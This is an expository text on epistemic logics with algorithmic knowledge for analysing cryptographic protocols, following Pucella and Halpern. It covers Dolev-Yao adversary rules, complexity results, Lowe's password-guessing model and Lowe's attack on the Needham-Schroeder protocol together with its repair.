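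The assumptions about keys and building messages translate into deduction rules. Control of the network has no rule, because it affects which messages the adversary comes to observe and belongs in the choice of states. In the notation used so far, Pucella's rules are as follows, where constr(m) means that the adversary can construct m:

| Ability | Rule |
|---|---|
| Use an observation | ob(recv(m)) ▷ recv(m) |
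| Receive | recv(m) ▷ has(m) |
| Decrypt | has(k⁻¹), has({m}_k) ▷ has(m) |
| Split | has(m1 · m2) ▷ has(m1) |
| Split | has(m1 · m2) ▷ has(m2) |
| Reuse | has(m) ▷ constr(m) |
| Encrypt | constr(k), constr(m) ▷ constr({m}_k) |
| Join | constr(m1), constr(m2) ▷ constr(m1 · m2) |

Suppose the adversary has received {m}_k1, k1⁻¹ and k2. The receiving and decrypting rules give has(m) and has(k2), the reuse rule gives constr(m) and constr(k2), and the encryption rule then gives constr({m}_k2), so the adversary can re-encrypt m under k2. The known attack on the original Needham-Schroeder protocol uses this step. A dishonest participant decrypts the message Alice sent him, re-encrypts the content with Bob's public key, and poses as Alice to Bob.

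The construction rules conclude constr rather than has because the adversary has never received {m}_k2. A rule that concluded has({m}_k2) would give the adversary explicit knowledge of something false.

These rules correspond to three sets that protocol analysts often use, which Pucella's survey defines for a set H of received messages. Parts(H) contains everything that occurs in H, including the contents of encrypted messages, and has(m) is true when m is in Parts(H). Analyzed(H) contains what the adversary can extract, and X has(m) is true when m is in Analyzed(H). Synthesized(Analyzed(H)) contains what the adversary can build from what it has extracted, which matches X constr(m).

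Pucella warns in the survey that "what the adversary can send" is hard to define precisely. Anyone can type any password, so in a sense every agent can send every message. The rules avoid this problem by letting the adversary construct messages only from those it already has. If the adversary is supposed to know Bob's public key from the start, the modeller therefore has to supply it, as an observation or with an additional rule.

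Shared-key ciphers also need a small change to the rules. The deductive system treats k and k⁻¹ as different expressions even when they stand for the same key, so an adversary who has k cannot decrypt {m}_k by the rules in the table. For keys that Alice and Bob share, the modeller can add a rule has(k), has({m}_k) ▷ has(m), but must restrict it to those keys. Otherwise anyone with a public key could decrypt messages encrypted with it.

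### A derivation in two states

Consider two states of the adversary. At s1 it has observed two messages,

recv({m}_k1) and recv({k1⁻¹}_k2),

so it holds m in encrypted form, and the key that would open it is itself encrypted with k2. At s2 it has made the same two observations and a third, recv(k2⁻¹).

The adversary implicitly knows has(m) at both states because m occurs inside a message it has received. Eve implicitly knows she has 17 for the same reason.

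At s2 it also has explicit knowledge, by the following deduction:

| Step | Derived fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ob(recv({m}_k1)) | observation |
| 2 | ob(recv({k1⁻¹}_k2)) | observation |
| 3 | ob(recv(k2⁻¹)) | observation |
| 4 | recv({m}_k1) | from 1 |
| 5 | recv({k1⁻¹}_k2) | from 2 |
| 6 | recv(k2⁻¹) | from 3 |
| 7 | has({m}_k1) | from 4, receiving |
| 8 | has({k1⁻¹}_k2) | from 5, receiving |
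| 9 | has(k2⁻¹) | from 6, receiving |
| 10 | has(k1⁻¹) | from 9 and 8, decrypting |
| 11 | has(m) | from 10 and 7, decrypting |

At s1, steps 3, 6 and 9 are missing. The adversary can still derive the other six facts in steps 1 to 8, but after that the rules for taking messages apart give nothing new. Decrypting {m}_k1 requires has(k1⁻¹). The adversary could get that only by decrypting {k1⁻¹}_k2, which requires has(k2⁻¹). The construction rules apply, but they never lead to a has fact. So X has(m) is false at s1, although K has(m) is true.

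The example also shows why recorded traffic is dangerous. The ciphertext {m}_k1 is the same in s1 and s2, and the adversary may have copied it long before s2. A key that arrives later lets the adversary obtain a second key, which decrypts the old message.

### From rules to axioms

Pucella first gives axioms that hold whatever the rules are. They include ordinary propositional logic and the usual laws for K: the two behind logical omniscience, the law that whatever an agent implicitly knows is true, and the laws that it implicitly knows what it does and does not implicitly know. Three more axioms concern X and Ob:

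- X1: X φ ⇒ K X φ
- X2: Ob(p) ⇒ X Ob(p)
- X3: Ob(p) ⇒ K Ob(p)

X1 and X3 hold because the agent makes the same observations at all states it cannot tell apart, so the same derivations succeed at each. X2 holds because a list with the single entry ob(p) counts as a deduction of ob(p). That deduction does not give X p, for which the agent needs a rule such as the first one in the Dolev-Yao table.

An agent also implicitly knows when it lacks explicit knowledge, which follows from X1 and the laws for K. Suppose ¬X φ. Whatever an agent implicitly knows is true, so ¬K X φ. The agent implicitly knows what it does not implicitly know, so K ¬K X φ. By X1, ¬K X φ implies ¬X φ, and the agent implicitly knows this implication, so K ¬X φ. However, an agent that explicitly knows φ need not explicitly know that it does. For X φ to imply X X φ, the agent needs the rule t ▷ xknow(t).

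These axioms are sound and complete for the class of all models, meaning that they prove exactly the formulas true at every state of every model. Once the analyst fixes a deductive system D, there is more to prove, and each rule t1, …, tn ▷ t supplies an axiom:

(X t1 ∧ … ∧ X tn) ⇒ X t

The decryption rule, for example, becomes (X has(k⁻¹) ∧ X has({m}_k)) ⇒ X has(m). Together with X2, which brings in the observations, these axioms can reproduce the table above line by line, proving that an adversary who has observed the three messages explicitly knows has(m).

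The axioms do not prove everything that is true of agents who use exactly the rules in D. For example, no Dolev-Yao rule has a negation as its conclusion, so an adversary limited to these rules never explicitly knows ¬has(m), and ¬X ¬has(m) is true at every state of every such model. But this formula does not follow from the axioms. If we add the rule ▷ not(has(m)), which lets the adversary conclude ¬has(m) from no premises, all the axioms remain true, since each only requires that the adversary know certain things if it knows certain others. But X ¬has(m) is now true, so ¬X ¬has(m) is false in a model of the axioms and cannot be proved from them.

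The axioms that come from D are therefore complete for a larger class, the models whose deductive system contains at least the rules of D. Pucella's proof takes a formula that the axioms do not refute and builds a model in which it is true. Wherever the formula requires X ψ, the proof adds a rule that derives ψ from no premises, which the larger class allows.

It is hard to see how a further axiom could close the gap. Such an axiom would have to express that the adversary knows has(m) only if it got m by receiving it, decrypting it or splitting it from a larger message. That would require listing infinitely many keys and larger messages, but a formula of this propositional logic is finite.

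Pucella does prove a partial result. If every X in a formula lies under an even number of negations (ignoring any X inside another X), then the formula is provable exactly when it is true in all models that use D itself. This covers claims that certain observations lead to X has(m), so an analyst can use the axioms to demonstrate attacks. It does not cover secrecy, ¬X has(m), because X is under one negation. To show that s1 is safe, an analyst has to reason about the deductive system from outside it, as in the argument that the adversary's derivations stop after six facts.

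### How hard the reasoning is

That argument was easy because the adversary had received only two messages. For larger cases, the analyst needs a procedure that decides whether a derivation exists, and for some deductive systems no such procedure exists. Pucella uses a property called locality, which guarantees an efficient procedure. A deduction of t from a set of facts is local if every expression in it occurs in t, in one of the starting facts, or in a rule. A deductive system is local if every fact that can be deduced from a set of facts has a local deduction from that set.

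The Dolev-Yao rules form a local system. The rules for decrypting and splitting messages yield only parts of what the adversary received. Without a restriction, the construction rules would produce {m}_k, {{m}_k}_k, and so on forever, but an adversary who wants to build a particular message only needs to build its parts.

Givan and McAllester, in *Polynomial-time Computation via Local Inference Relations*, explain why locality makes derivability decidable in polynomial time. Only finitely many facts can occur in a local deduction, so a computer can apply all the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. Suppose the rules are those for observing, receiving, decrypting and splitting, and the received messages and the target have n distinct parts, counting keys (at s1, n is 6). There are at most 3n facts, since each part can occur in an ob, a recv or a has fact. The decryption rule has two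 variables, m and k, so there are at most n² ways to apply it, and the splitting rules have no more. Every round adds at least one fact or ends the search, so there are at most about 3n rounds, and the total work grows roughly as n³.

Locality therefore makes ¬X has(m) easy to check, even though the axioms cannot prove it. Protocol analysts call the question of whether a party has a message the "intruder deduction problem", which *Elementary Deduction Problem for Locally Stable Theories with Normal Forms* (2013) defines as whether a passive eavesdropper can obtain a piece of information from the messages on the network. For messages that satisfy no additional algebraic equations, *A proof theoretic analysis of intruder theories* (2008) gives a polynomial-time procedure for a version with blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing its content.

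Restricting agents to local systems is only a small limitation in principle, because Givan and McAllester prove that a local set of rules can define any property of expressions that a computer can check in polynomial time. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether it is local, though they identify large classes that a computer can recognise. An analyst who adds a new cryptographic operation to the Dolev-Yao rules therefore has to prove again that the rules are local, possibly by hand.

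A separate question is how hard it is to reason in the logic itself. Pucella asks whether a given formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some state of some model. The answer depends on how much freedom there is in choosing the model:

| Agents | Deductive system | Difficulty of deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any | NP-complete |
| One | Fixed, no further conditions | At least NP-hard, and arbitrarily hard for some systems |
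| One | Fixed and local, limited observations | NP-complete |
| Two or more | Any | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | Fixed, each one tractable | PSPACE-hard, and solvable in exponential time |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete in both ordinary propositional logic and the logic of K for one agent, so adding X and Ob does not move the problem to a harder class.

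When the deductive system is unrestricted, the proof replaces each formula X ψ and each Ob(p) with its own new basic proposition, and adds conditions corresponding to X1, X2 and X3. The resulting formula is about K alone. A modeller who can choose the rules freely can always give the new propositions the required truth values.

With a fixed system, the computer has to check actual derivations, so the complexity result depends on how hard they are to check. Locality is sufficient for NP-completeness but not necessary, since the proof works for any system whose derivability problem is in NP. The proof also requires a limit on the observations, because a small formula could otherwise have a model with a set O so large that even an efficient search through it could take too long. Pucella states the limit as a number of observations at most polynomial in the length of the formula, but the proof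 uses a limit on their total length.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP. With several agents, the added difficulty comes from K rather than X. With one agent, a satisfiable formula always has a small model in which the agent cannot tell any two states apart. This no longer holds once a formula can describe what Alice knows about what Bob does not know. For several agents with fixed, tractable systems, the exact difficulty is not known, but it lies between the two bounds in the table.

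### Reasoning about another agent's explicit knowledge

With several agents, a state is (e, O_1, …, O_n), where O_i is agent i's set of observations, and each agent i has its own deductive system D_i. K_i φ holds at a state if φ is true at every state with the same O_i, and X_i φ holds if φ can be derived from O_i using D_i. Alice wants K_A ¬X_E has_E(m) to hold, which means that has_E(m) cannot be derived from Eve's observations using Eve's rules at any state where Alice's observations are the same as in the current one.

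Each agent's rules stay the same throughout a model, whereas the general definition of algorithmic knowledge allows an agent to have different algorithms in different states. A modeller can still represent Alice's uncertainty about what Eve can do by treating Eve's ability as an observation. Let "breaker" mean that Eve owns a machine that breaks the cipher. Eve then gets the rule ob_E(breaker), has_E({m}_k) ▷ has_E(m), which has no effect in states where she has no machine. If Alice considers it possible that Eve has one, K_A ¬X_E has_E(m) is false once Eve has {m}_k.

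Alice can also reason explicitly about Eve by working through Eve's derivations herself. Pucella takes this idea, called simulative inference, from Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, whose logic allows many different reasoning mechanisms and gives conditions under which simulating another agent's mechanism leads only to correct conclusions. Alice's deductive system permits simulative inference about Eve if it contains the rule

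ob_E(t) ▷ xknow_E(ob_E(t))

and, for every rule t1, …, tn ▷ t of Eve's, the copy

xknow_E(t1), …, xknow_E(tn) ▷ xknow_E(t).

Suppose Alice assumes that Eve taps her line, so Alice has the rule ob_A(sent_A(m)) ▷ ob_E(recv_E(m)). She sends {m}_k and later, by mistake, sends k⁻¹ unencrypted. From her two observations, Alice derives that Eve observed both messages, then that Eve explicitly knows that Eve has {m}_k and k⁻¹, and finally, with the copied decryption rule, xknow_E(has_E(m)). So X_A X_E has_E(m) is true, and Alice can work out that Eve has her secret.

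Alice's conclusion is reliable only if her assumptions about Eve are correct. If nobody was tapping the line, or if Eve lacks the decryption rule, Alice explicitly "knows" something false. Simulating Eve's reasoning also cannot show Alice what Eve doesn't know, because the copied rules yield only facts that Eve knows. To derive X_A ¬X_E has_E(m), Alice would have to survey all of Eve's possible derivations and be sure that she had not missed any of Eve's observations.

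Pucella's logic has no operator for what several agents could derive together, which matters if two eavesdroppers collude and one has {m}_k while the other has k⁻¹. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) has such operators for agents with belief bases. A group's explicit belief comes from merging its members' bases, and its implicit belief is whatever follows from the merged base. What the two eavesdroppers could deduce by pooling their messages would be an implicit belief in that logic, but corresponds to explicit knowledge in Pucella's sense.

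### Absent messages, false observations and abbreviations

Adding observations never removes a derivation, so explicit knowledge is monotonic. If X φ is true at a state with observations O, it is true at every state of the model whose observations include O. This suits has(m), since an adversary who has extracted a message still has it when more messages arrive.

Defining explicit knowledge as what can be derived from observations does not suit facts about what has not happened. At s1 the adversary has not received k2⁻¹, and it implicitly knows this. If its rules let it derive ¬Ob(recv(k2⁻¹)) at s1, they would also let it do so at s2, which contains all the observations of s1, but there the conclusion is false. So no rules that avoid false conclusions can give the adversary this explicit knowledge at s1.

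Honest agents face the same restriction. A program that resends a message until it is acknowledged has to establish that no acknowledgement has arrived yet. A general knowledge algorithm can do this by searching the whole local state and finding none. A deductive agent can do it only if the absence is itself a timestamped observation, such as "no acknowledgement by time 5", which stays true whatever arrives later. However, Pucella does not include time in the states and leaves open how to treat observations made over time, especially by agents without a common clock.

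Observations can also be wrong. Suppose Alice is holding a wax apple and the agent observes holds(alice, apple). With the rule ob(p) ▷ p, the agent explicitly knows that Alice is holding an apple, although she is not. The agent does not know this implicitly, because implicit knowledge is always true.

Pucella's rules for propositional reasoning are incomplete but very fast, and adding them to a local system keeps it local. They include t, not(t) ▷ false and false ▷ t. If an agent that can derive holds(alice, apple) also observes that Alice's hands are empty, and has a rule that takes it from there to not(holds(alice, apple)), it can derive every formula in the language. Dropping those two rules would not help, because the others let the agent go from φ to φ ∨ ψ, and from φ ∨ ψ and ¬φ to ψ, for any ψ.

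Such errors cannot occur if observations are reliable, so that p is true wherever the agent observes it, and each rule leads from truths only to truths at every state. Whatever the agent derives is then true. Since the agent derives the same facts at all states it cannot tell apart, each of these facts is true at all of them, and X φ implies K φ. The Dolev-Yao rules for taking messages apart lead only from truths to truths, because any part of a part of a received message is itself part of a received message.

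Like many logicians, Pucella takes only ¬ and ∧ as basic and defines φ ∨ ψ as an abbreviation of ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ). The two are then the same formula, so an agent that explicitly knows one explicitly knows the other, whatever its rules. This convention is awkward for an operator meant to avoid automatic knowledge of equivalent formulas.

Abbreviations can also block an inference that looks trivial. Pucella defines φ ⇒ ψ as ¬φ ∨ ψ, so p ⇒ q stands for ¬(¬¬p ∧ ¬q). The fast propositional rules include a form of modus ponens, not(and(t, not(t′))), t ▷ t′. To apply it to p ⇒ q, the agent must substitute ¬¬p for t, so it needs to have derived ¬¬p and not just p. The rules also include t ▷ not(not(t)), which lets the agent derive ¬¬p from p. Without that rule, an agent could explicitly know p and p ⇒ q, have modus ponens among its rules, and still not explicitly know q.

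As a remedy, Pucella suggests giving ∨ and ⇒ their own symbols in both the logic and the deductive system. The modeller can then write modus ponens as implies(t, t′), t ▷ t′ and decide separately whether the agent can convert between p ⇒ q and ¬p ∨ q.

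## Describing an adversary by the algorithm it uses

Most logics for analyzing protocols have one kind of adversary built in. They contain an operator for "the adversary can see m", and its definition requires the adversary to hold the right key. To model a stronger or weaker adversary, an analyst has to redefine the operator, which changes the logic. Halpern and Pucella keep the same logic and change only the adversary's knowledge algorithm.

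A passive adversary, Eve, has a history that contains only intercept events. She gets a copy of every message that anyone sends, and nobody addresses a message to her.

### The Dolev-Yao algorithm

Eve starts with some keys, typically everyone's public keys. Given the formula has_E(m), the algorithm does the following:

1. If m is one of the initial keys, answer "Yes".
2. Collect keys. Go through every message Eve has received or intercepted, splitting joined messages and decrypting encrypted ones whenever the collection contains the right key. Add every key found in this way, and repeat until a pass adds no new key.
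3. Go through the messages once more with the full collection, looking for m. If m turns up, answer "Yes".
4. Otherwise, answer "?".

Step 2 has to repeat because one key may unlock another. Take the state s2 from the last section, in which the adversary has received {m}_k1, {k1⁻¹}_k2 and k2⁻¹, and suppose it has no initial keys:

| Pass | Keys at the start | Messages that open | New key |
|---|---|---|---|
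| 1 | none | none | k2⁻¹ |
| 2 | k2⁻¹ | {k1⁻¹}_k2 | k1⁻¹ |
| 3 | k2⁻¹, k1⁻¹ | {k1⁻¹}_k2, {m}_k1 | none |

Step 3 then finds m inside {m}_k1, and the answer is "Yes". At s1, where the adversary never received k2⁻¹, the first pass adds no key and the answer is "?". Every pass except the last adds a key, so the collecting always ends.

Halpern and Pucella's pseudocode for step 2 has two mistakes. It reads received messages but not intercepted ones, so a passive Eve would have nothing to read, and it replaces the collection on each pass instead of adding to it. Their main result about the algorithm holds only if it works as described here.

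That result, their Proposition 4.1, states that the algorithm answers "Yes" to has_E(m) exactly when the Dolev-Yao rules for taking messages apart derive m from Eve's messages and initial keys. The easy direction is that m is derivable whenever the algorithm answers "Yes", because the algorithm only picks up messages, splits them or decrypts them with keys it has found, and each of these steps applies a rule.

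For the other direction, suppose the rules derive m. Unless Eve received m itself, the last rule in the derivation extracted m from a larger message, an earlier rule extracted that message from a still larger one, and so on back to some message m′ that Eve received. Apart from these messages, the derivation uses only decryption keys, and the collection contains all of them. If any were missing, the first missing one in the derivation would lie inside a message that the collected keys can open, so another pass would have found it. So m lies inside m′, Eve can undo every encryption around it, and step 3 finds it. Because m lies inside a single received message, the algorithm can search the messages one at a time, although the keys may come from many different ones.

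The proof relies on the usual Dolev-Yao assumptions. There are no collisions, and Eve can always recognise a joined or encrypted message as such.

### Why the answer is "?" and not "No"

In a 2006 preprint of the same paper, Halpern and Pucella had the algorithm answer "No" in step 4, when its search has found nothing. Pucella's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Resource-Bounded Knowledge* (2004), had done the same. This answer makes the algorithm unsound, because Eve implicitly has 17 as soon as she intercepts {17}_k, even if she lacks the key.

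The error would also spread to other formulas. For a formula built with ¬ or ∧, the algorithm combines its answers for the parts, so a "No" to has_E(17) becomes a "Yes" to ¬has_E(17). Eve would then explicitly know that she does not have 17, even though she holds a message that contains it. In the published version, the negation of "?" is also "?", so she does not explicitly know whether she has 17.

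The change leaves claims about secrecy untouched, since "No" and "?" both make X_E has_E(17) false.

### A key sent bit by bit

Halpern and Pucella use a toy protocol, Duck-Duck-Goose, to show what the Dolev-Yao adversary misses. Alice has an n-bit key and sends its bits unencrypted, one at a time. An eavesdropper, Eve, knows the key if she knows the protocol and has copied all the bits. But the Dolev-Yao algorithm finds only n one-bit messages in her history, none of which contains the key, so it answers "?".

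Implicit knowledge gives the right result here. The system contains only runs of this protocol, and in every run the bits Alice sends are the bits of her key. After j bits, Eve considers 2^(n−j) keys possible, so after the last bit only one remains. The analyst therefore needs an algorithm that uses the protocol in the same way. Halpern and Pucella's algorithm answers "Yes" to has_E(k) if the bits recorded in Eve's local state form k, and "?" otherwise.

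Halpern and Pucella let Eve combine this algorithm with the Dolev-Yao algorithm by trying Dolev-Yao first and running this one if the answer is not "Yes". This is not quite enough for Eve to read Alice's mail. If she has {m}_k and all the bits of k, the combined algorithm answers "Yes" for k but "?" for m, because k is never passed to the Dolev-Yao part. For Eve to get m, the modeller has to add k to the key collection in step 2.

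Keeping the Dolev-Yao rules and adding one that joins bits into keys would make the adversary unrealistically strong. Once Eve has received one 0 and one 1, she can derive every string of bits, and therefore every key and the content of every encrypted message on the network. She can derive the right key in only about n steps, but she does not know which of the 2^n strings to derive. Konolige's deduction model had the same problem with N, whose factors Eve could derive in the model but could not find in practice.

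Halpern and Pucella conclude that derivation rules cannot conveniently describe every adversary. Their Duck-Duck-Goose example supports only a modest version of this claim. A modeller could record each bit with its position and add one rule that derives the key from all n labelled bits, and the rules would then give the same answers as the algorithm. The example does show that the description of the adversary has to include knowledge of the protocol, and that a fixed list of operations on messages is not enough.

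The algorithm also returns "?" unless Eve has every bit of the key. If she is missing one bit, only two keys remain, and she could try both on an intercepted message. Representing that attack requires an adversary who can guess a key and then check the guess.

### Guessing a password

Gavin Lowe (2004) models an adversary that guesses a value, typically a badly chosen password, and then tries to verify the guess. Halpern and Pucella turn a slightly simplified version of this model into a knowledge algorithm.

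Their example is a login protocol. Alice sends her name to a server, which replies with a nonce n_s as a challenge. Alice encrypts n_s with her password p_A and sends back {n_s}_pA. The server also knows the password, so it can do the same encryption and compare the results.

The password never crosses the network, and the Dolev-Yao algorithm returns "?" for has_E(p_A). But Eve has copied n_s and {n_s}_pA. She can take a likely password g, compute {n_s}_g and check whether it equals {n_s}_pA. If it does not, she tries another password. She does this without contacting the server, so a limit on failed logins does not protect Alice from this attack.

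Lowe's definition makes precise when Eve's information is enough to confirm a guess. Let H be the set of her messages and initial keys, and let m be the guess. The definition considers sequences of single steps, each of which encrypts a message, decrypts one, or takes the first or second part of a joined message. H validates m if some sequence meets these conditions:

1. Eve can carry out the whole sequence starting from H and m.
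2. One of its steps produces a value v, called the validator.
3. Eve could not have obtained all the inputs to that step from H alone.
4. She can check v in one of three ways: (a) the sequence also produces v by a different step; (b) v is already in H, or is m itself; (c) v is a key, and she can also derive its inverse.

In addition, no step may undo an earlier one.

For the login protocol, the sequence has a single step, which encrypts n_s with the guess p_A, and the validator is the result, {n_s}_pA. Condition 3 holds because Eve could not have obtained p_A from H alone. She can check the validator by method (b) because she copied {n_s}_pA, so it is in H. With a wrong guess g, the step gives {n_s}_g, which is not in H.

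Method (a) applies if, for example, Alice uses her password to encrypt the same nonce n twice, once alone as {n}_pA and once joined to another nonce n′ as {n · n′}_pA. Eve decrypts both with a guessed password and checks whether the first result equals the first part of the second. A wrong password would give two different numbers. Method (c) applies if a server sends Alice her private key encrypted with her password. Eve decrypts it with her guess and checks whether the result matches Alice's public key.

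Condition 3 and the ban on undoing steps rule out checks that any guess would pass. Without condition 3, Eve could derive a message she already had, without using her guess, and count that as confirmation. Without the ban, she could encrypt n_s with any guess g, decrypt the result with g, and get back n_s, which is in H.

The knowledge algorithm first runs the Dolev-Yao algorithm. If that does not return "Yes", it searches for a validator. It tries only encryptions whose result occurs in Eve's messages, since otherwise it could go on encrypting forever. Halpern and Pucella prove that the knowledge algorithm returns "Yes" exactly when the rules derive m or H validates m.

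They leave out one of Lowe's steps, joining two messages, and remark that it would be easy to add. The omission matters for some protocols. Suppose Alice joins her password p_A to a nonce n that Eve knows, encrypts the result with the server's public key, and sends {p_A · n}_kS. To check a guess g, Eve has to join g to n, encrypt the result with the public key, and compare it with Alice's message. An algorithm that cannot join messages will miss this attack.

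Lowe's conditions do not limit how many guesses Eve needs. If she knows one nonce n that Alice encrypted with a 128-bit key k, then H contains n and {n}_k, and it validates k just as it validates a password. The formula has_E(k) already contains the right guess and the algorithm only has to check it, so the algorithm answers "Yes" even though Eve could never find k by trying keys. A modeller who wants to represent attacks on weak passwords has to restrict the guesses, for example to a word list. Pucella suggests making such a list part of the adversary's initial state.

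Researchers have also disagreed about how to define a guessing attack. Newcomb and Lowe (2005), in *A computational justification for guessing attack formalisms*, acknowledge that the earlier definition came from inspecting known attacks. They justify it with a more intuitive one, on which a value is verifiable if some computation can tell the correct guess from every other value. Li and Wang (2011) still found no consensus, and proposed a definition that does not depend on a particular model of the intruder. In a logic with algorithmic knowledge, such a disagreement is only about which algorithm to give Eve, and the secrecy of the password is written ¬X_E has_E(p_A) in every case.

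Halpern and Pucella give a proof that has_E(m) is true whenever one of their algorithms answers "Yes" to m, but the result does not hold for has_E as they define it, which requires m to occur inside a message that Eve has received or intercepted. In three cases, the algorithm answers "Yes" but has_E is false. An initial key need not occur in any message. The Duck-Duck-Goose key occurs in none of the messages that carry its bits. The password in the login protocol is the key of {n_s}_pA, and a key is not part of the messages it encrypts.

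A modeller can remove the problem by widening the definition, so that has_E(m) is also true if m is an initial key, if m is the key of an encrypted message that Eve has, or if the bits she has recorded form m. If there are no collisions, Eve's local state determines all of these facts, so she still implicitly knows has_E(m) whenever it is true. The wider definition does not change whether X_E has_E(m) is true, since that depends only on the algorithm.

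### Adversaries who send messages

An adversary that only listens can steal a secret but cannot impersonate someone else. An active adversary can also block messages, replace them and send its own, so the model must specify which messages the adversary can send.

Halpern and Pucella settle this with the same algorithm. In a local state ℓ, Eve has available every message m for which her algorithm answers "Yes" to has_E(m). The set C(ℓ) contains these messages and everything she can build from them by joining and encrypting. A system with an active adversary has to meet two conditions:

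- every message that Eve intercepts is one that some agent sent;
- every message that Eve sends is in C(ℓ), where ℓ is her local state at that moment.

She may put any name she likes on a message as its sender.

Eve's algorithm now determines which runs exist, as well as which formulas X_E φ are true. Suppose Eve attacks the login protocol. If she uses the Dolev-Yao algorithm, she cannot answer a new challenge from the server, because C(ℓ) never contains p_A. If she uses Lowe's guessing algorithm, C(ℓ) contains p_A once she has watched Alice log in, so the system gains runs in which Eve logs in as Alice. The server cannot distinguish these runs from ones in which Alice logs in herself, so it no longer implicitly knows that it is dealing with Alice, even when it is.

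An active adversary may be an outsider or an insider. Other agents know about an insider and may start a session with it, as they would with any other user of the network. For an outsider, Halpern and Pucella add the condition that no agent ever addresses a message to the adversary. This condition's importance became clear only in 1995, when Lowe found an attack on one of the best-known protocols in the literature.

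### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It lets two agents confirm each other's identity. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from a server, and Lowe leaves these out by assuming that everyone already has everyone else's public key. Three messages remain:

1. Alice to Bob: {n_A · A}_kB
2. Bob to Alice: {n_A · n_B}_kA
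3. Alice to Bob: {n_B}_kB

Here k_A and k_B are the public keys of Alice and Bob, and A is Alice's name. The protocol differs from the Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol only in omitting Bob's name from message 2. In both protocols, each agent takes the return of its own nonce as proof that it is talking to the other, on the reasoning that nobody else could have decrypted it.

This reasoning is correct against an outsider. Alice and Bob never address a message to the adversary, so the nonces are encrypted only with honest agents' public keys. Pucella proves that the original protocol achieves its goals in this case, except in the unlikely runs where the adversary guesses a nonce or the two nonces are equal.

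Pucella allowed the adversary to guess nonces because a pure Dolev-Yao outsider is implausibly weak. Such an outsider can build messages only from what it has extracted, and in this protocol it never extracts a nonce. It therefore cannot produce a message of the form {n · A}_kB, so as soon as Bob receives message 1, he implicitly knows that Alice made it at some time. In reality, anyone can pick a number, join it to Alice's name and encrypt the result with Bob's public key.

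A common remedy is to let the adversary create nonces, but only new ones that nobody else ever uses. Pucella objects that honest agents could then use 1, 2, 3 and so on as nonces without any loss of security in the model, since the adversary could never produce a number they use. Real nonces have to be unpredictable as well as unique, and Pucella points out that unpredictability is about what the adversary can know.

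### Lowe's attack

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that an insider can pose as one agent to another. Let Eve be an ordinary user of the network, with a public key k_E and the matching private key. Alice starts a session with her, and Eve uses Alice's messages to start a session with Bob in Alice's name. The table gives the nonces that Eve has implicitly (K_E has_E is true) and explicitly (X_E has_E is true) after each message, if she uses the Dolev-Yao algorithm:

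| Step | Message | Implicitly | Explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Eve: {n_A · A}_kE | n_A | n_A |
| 2 | Eve, posing as Alice, to Bob: {n_A · A}_kB | n_A | n_A |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Eve intercepts it: {n_A · n_B}_kA | n_A, n_B | n_A |
| 4 | Eve to Alice: {n_A · n_B}_kA | n_A, n_B | n_A |
| 5 | Alice to Eve: {n_B}_kE | n_A, n_B | n_A, n_B |
| 6 | Eve, posing as Alice, to Bob: {n_B}_kB | n_A, n_B | n_A, n_B |

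In step 1, Alice wants to talk to Eve and sends her the nonce n_A, as the protocol requires. Eve decrypts the message with her private key, so she has n_A both implicitly and explicitly.

In step 2, Eve takes the n_A · A she found and encrypts it with Bob's public key, k_B. Her algorithm answers "Yes" for both, so the new message is in C(ℓ). Eve learns nothing new in this step, but Bob sees the message as the opening of a session with Alice.

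In step 3, Bob chooses n_B and replies to Alice, and Eve intercepts the reply. It contains n_B, so has_E(n_B) becomes true, and Eve implicitly knows that it is true. She does not have Alice's private key, so her algorithm answers "?" for n_B.

In step 4, Eve passes the reply on to Alice as if it were her own. She can do this without decrypting it, because the algorithm returns "Yes" for the encrypted message as a whole. Alice expects a message from Eve that contains n_A and a new nonce, encrypted with k_A. The reply has that form, and nothing in it indicates that the new nonce came from Bob.

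In step 5, Alice decrypts Bob's message and sends n_B back to Eve, who Alice believes chose it. Alice encrypts n_B with k_E, so Eve can decrypt it, and the algorithm now returns "Yes" for n_B.

In step 6, Eve encrypts n_B with Bob's public key and sends it to him. Bob has now received everything he expects from Alice, so he completes the session.

Eve's implicit possessions do not change after step 3. The harm occurs in step 5, when X_E has_E(n_B) becomes true as well.

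Bob wants K_B ¬X_E has_E(n_B) to hold, meaning that he knows the adversary cannot compute his nonce. This formula is false after the attack, but it is also false after an honest session between Alice and Bob. Bob's history in the honest session is the same as his history in some run of the attack, so he cannot rule the attack out. If the adversary is an outsider, the attack runs do not exist, and the formula is true after an honest session. The two systems have the same protocol and the same adversary algorithm, and differ only in whether anyone may address a message to Eve.

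The consequences can be serious because designers had suggested using the two nonces to prove identity in later messages. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank. Eve sends a message containing n_A, n_B and an instruction to move £1,000 from Alice's account to her own, and the bank takes the message to be from Alice.

### The repair

Lowe's repair adds the sender's name to message 2, which becomes {n_A · n_B · B}_kA. Steps 1 and 2 of the attack work as before, and in step 3 Eve intercepts the new message. If she passes it on, Alice decrypts it, finds Bob's name where she expects Eve's, and does not continue. Eve would have to send {n_A · n_B · E}_kA instead, and she needs n_B to build it. Her algorithm returns "?" for n_B, so the message is not in C(ℓ). Step 5 never happens, and Eve has n_B only implicitly.

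After step 3, K_E has_E(n_B) is true in both versions of the protocol. Only the formula with X_E registers the effect of the repair.

Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* then analysed both versions with FDR, a program that checks all the possible behaviours of a system against a specification. For the original protocol, FDR found the attack, a run in which Bob completes a session with Alice that she never started. It found no run in which Alice completes a session with Bob without his taking part. This fits the attack, in which Alice correctly believes she is talking to Eve and only Bob is deceived. For the repaired protocol, FDR found no attack on a system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single session.

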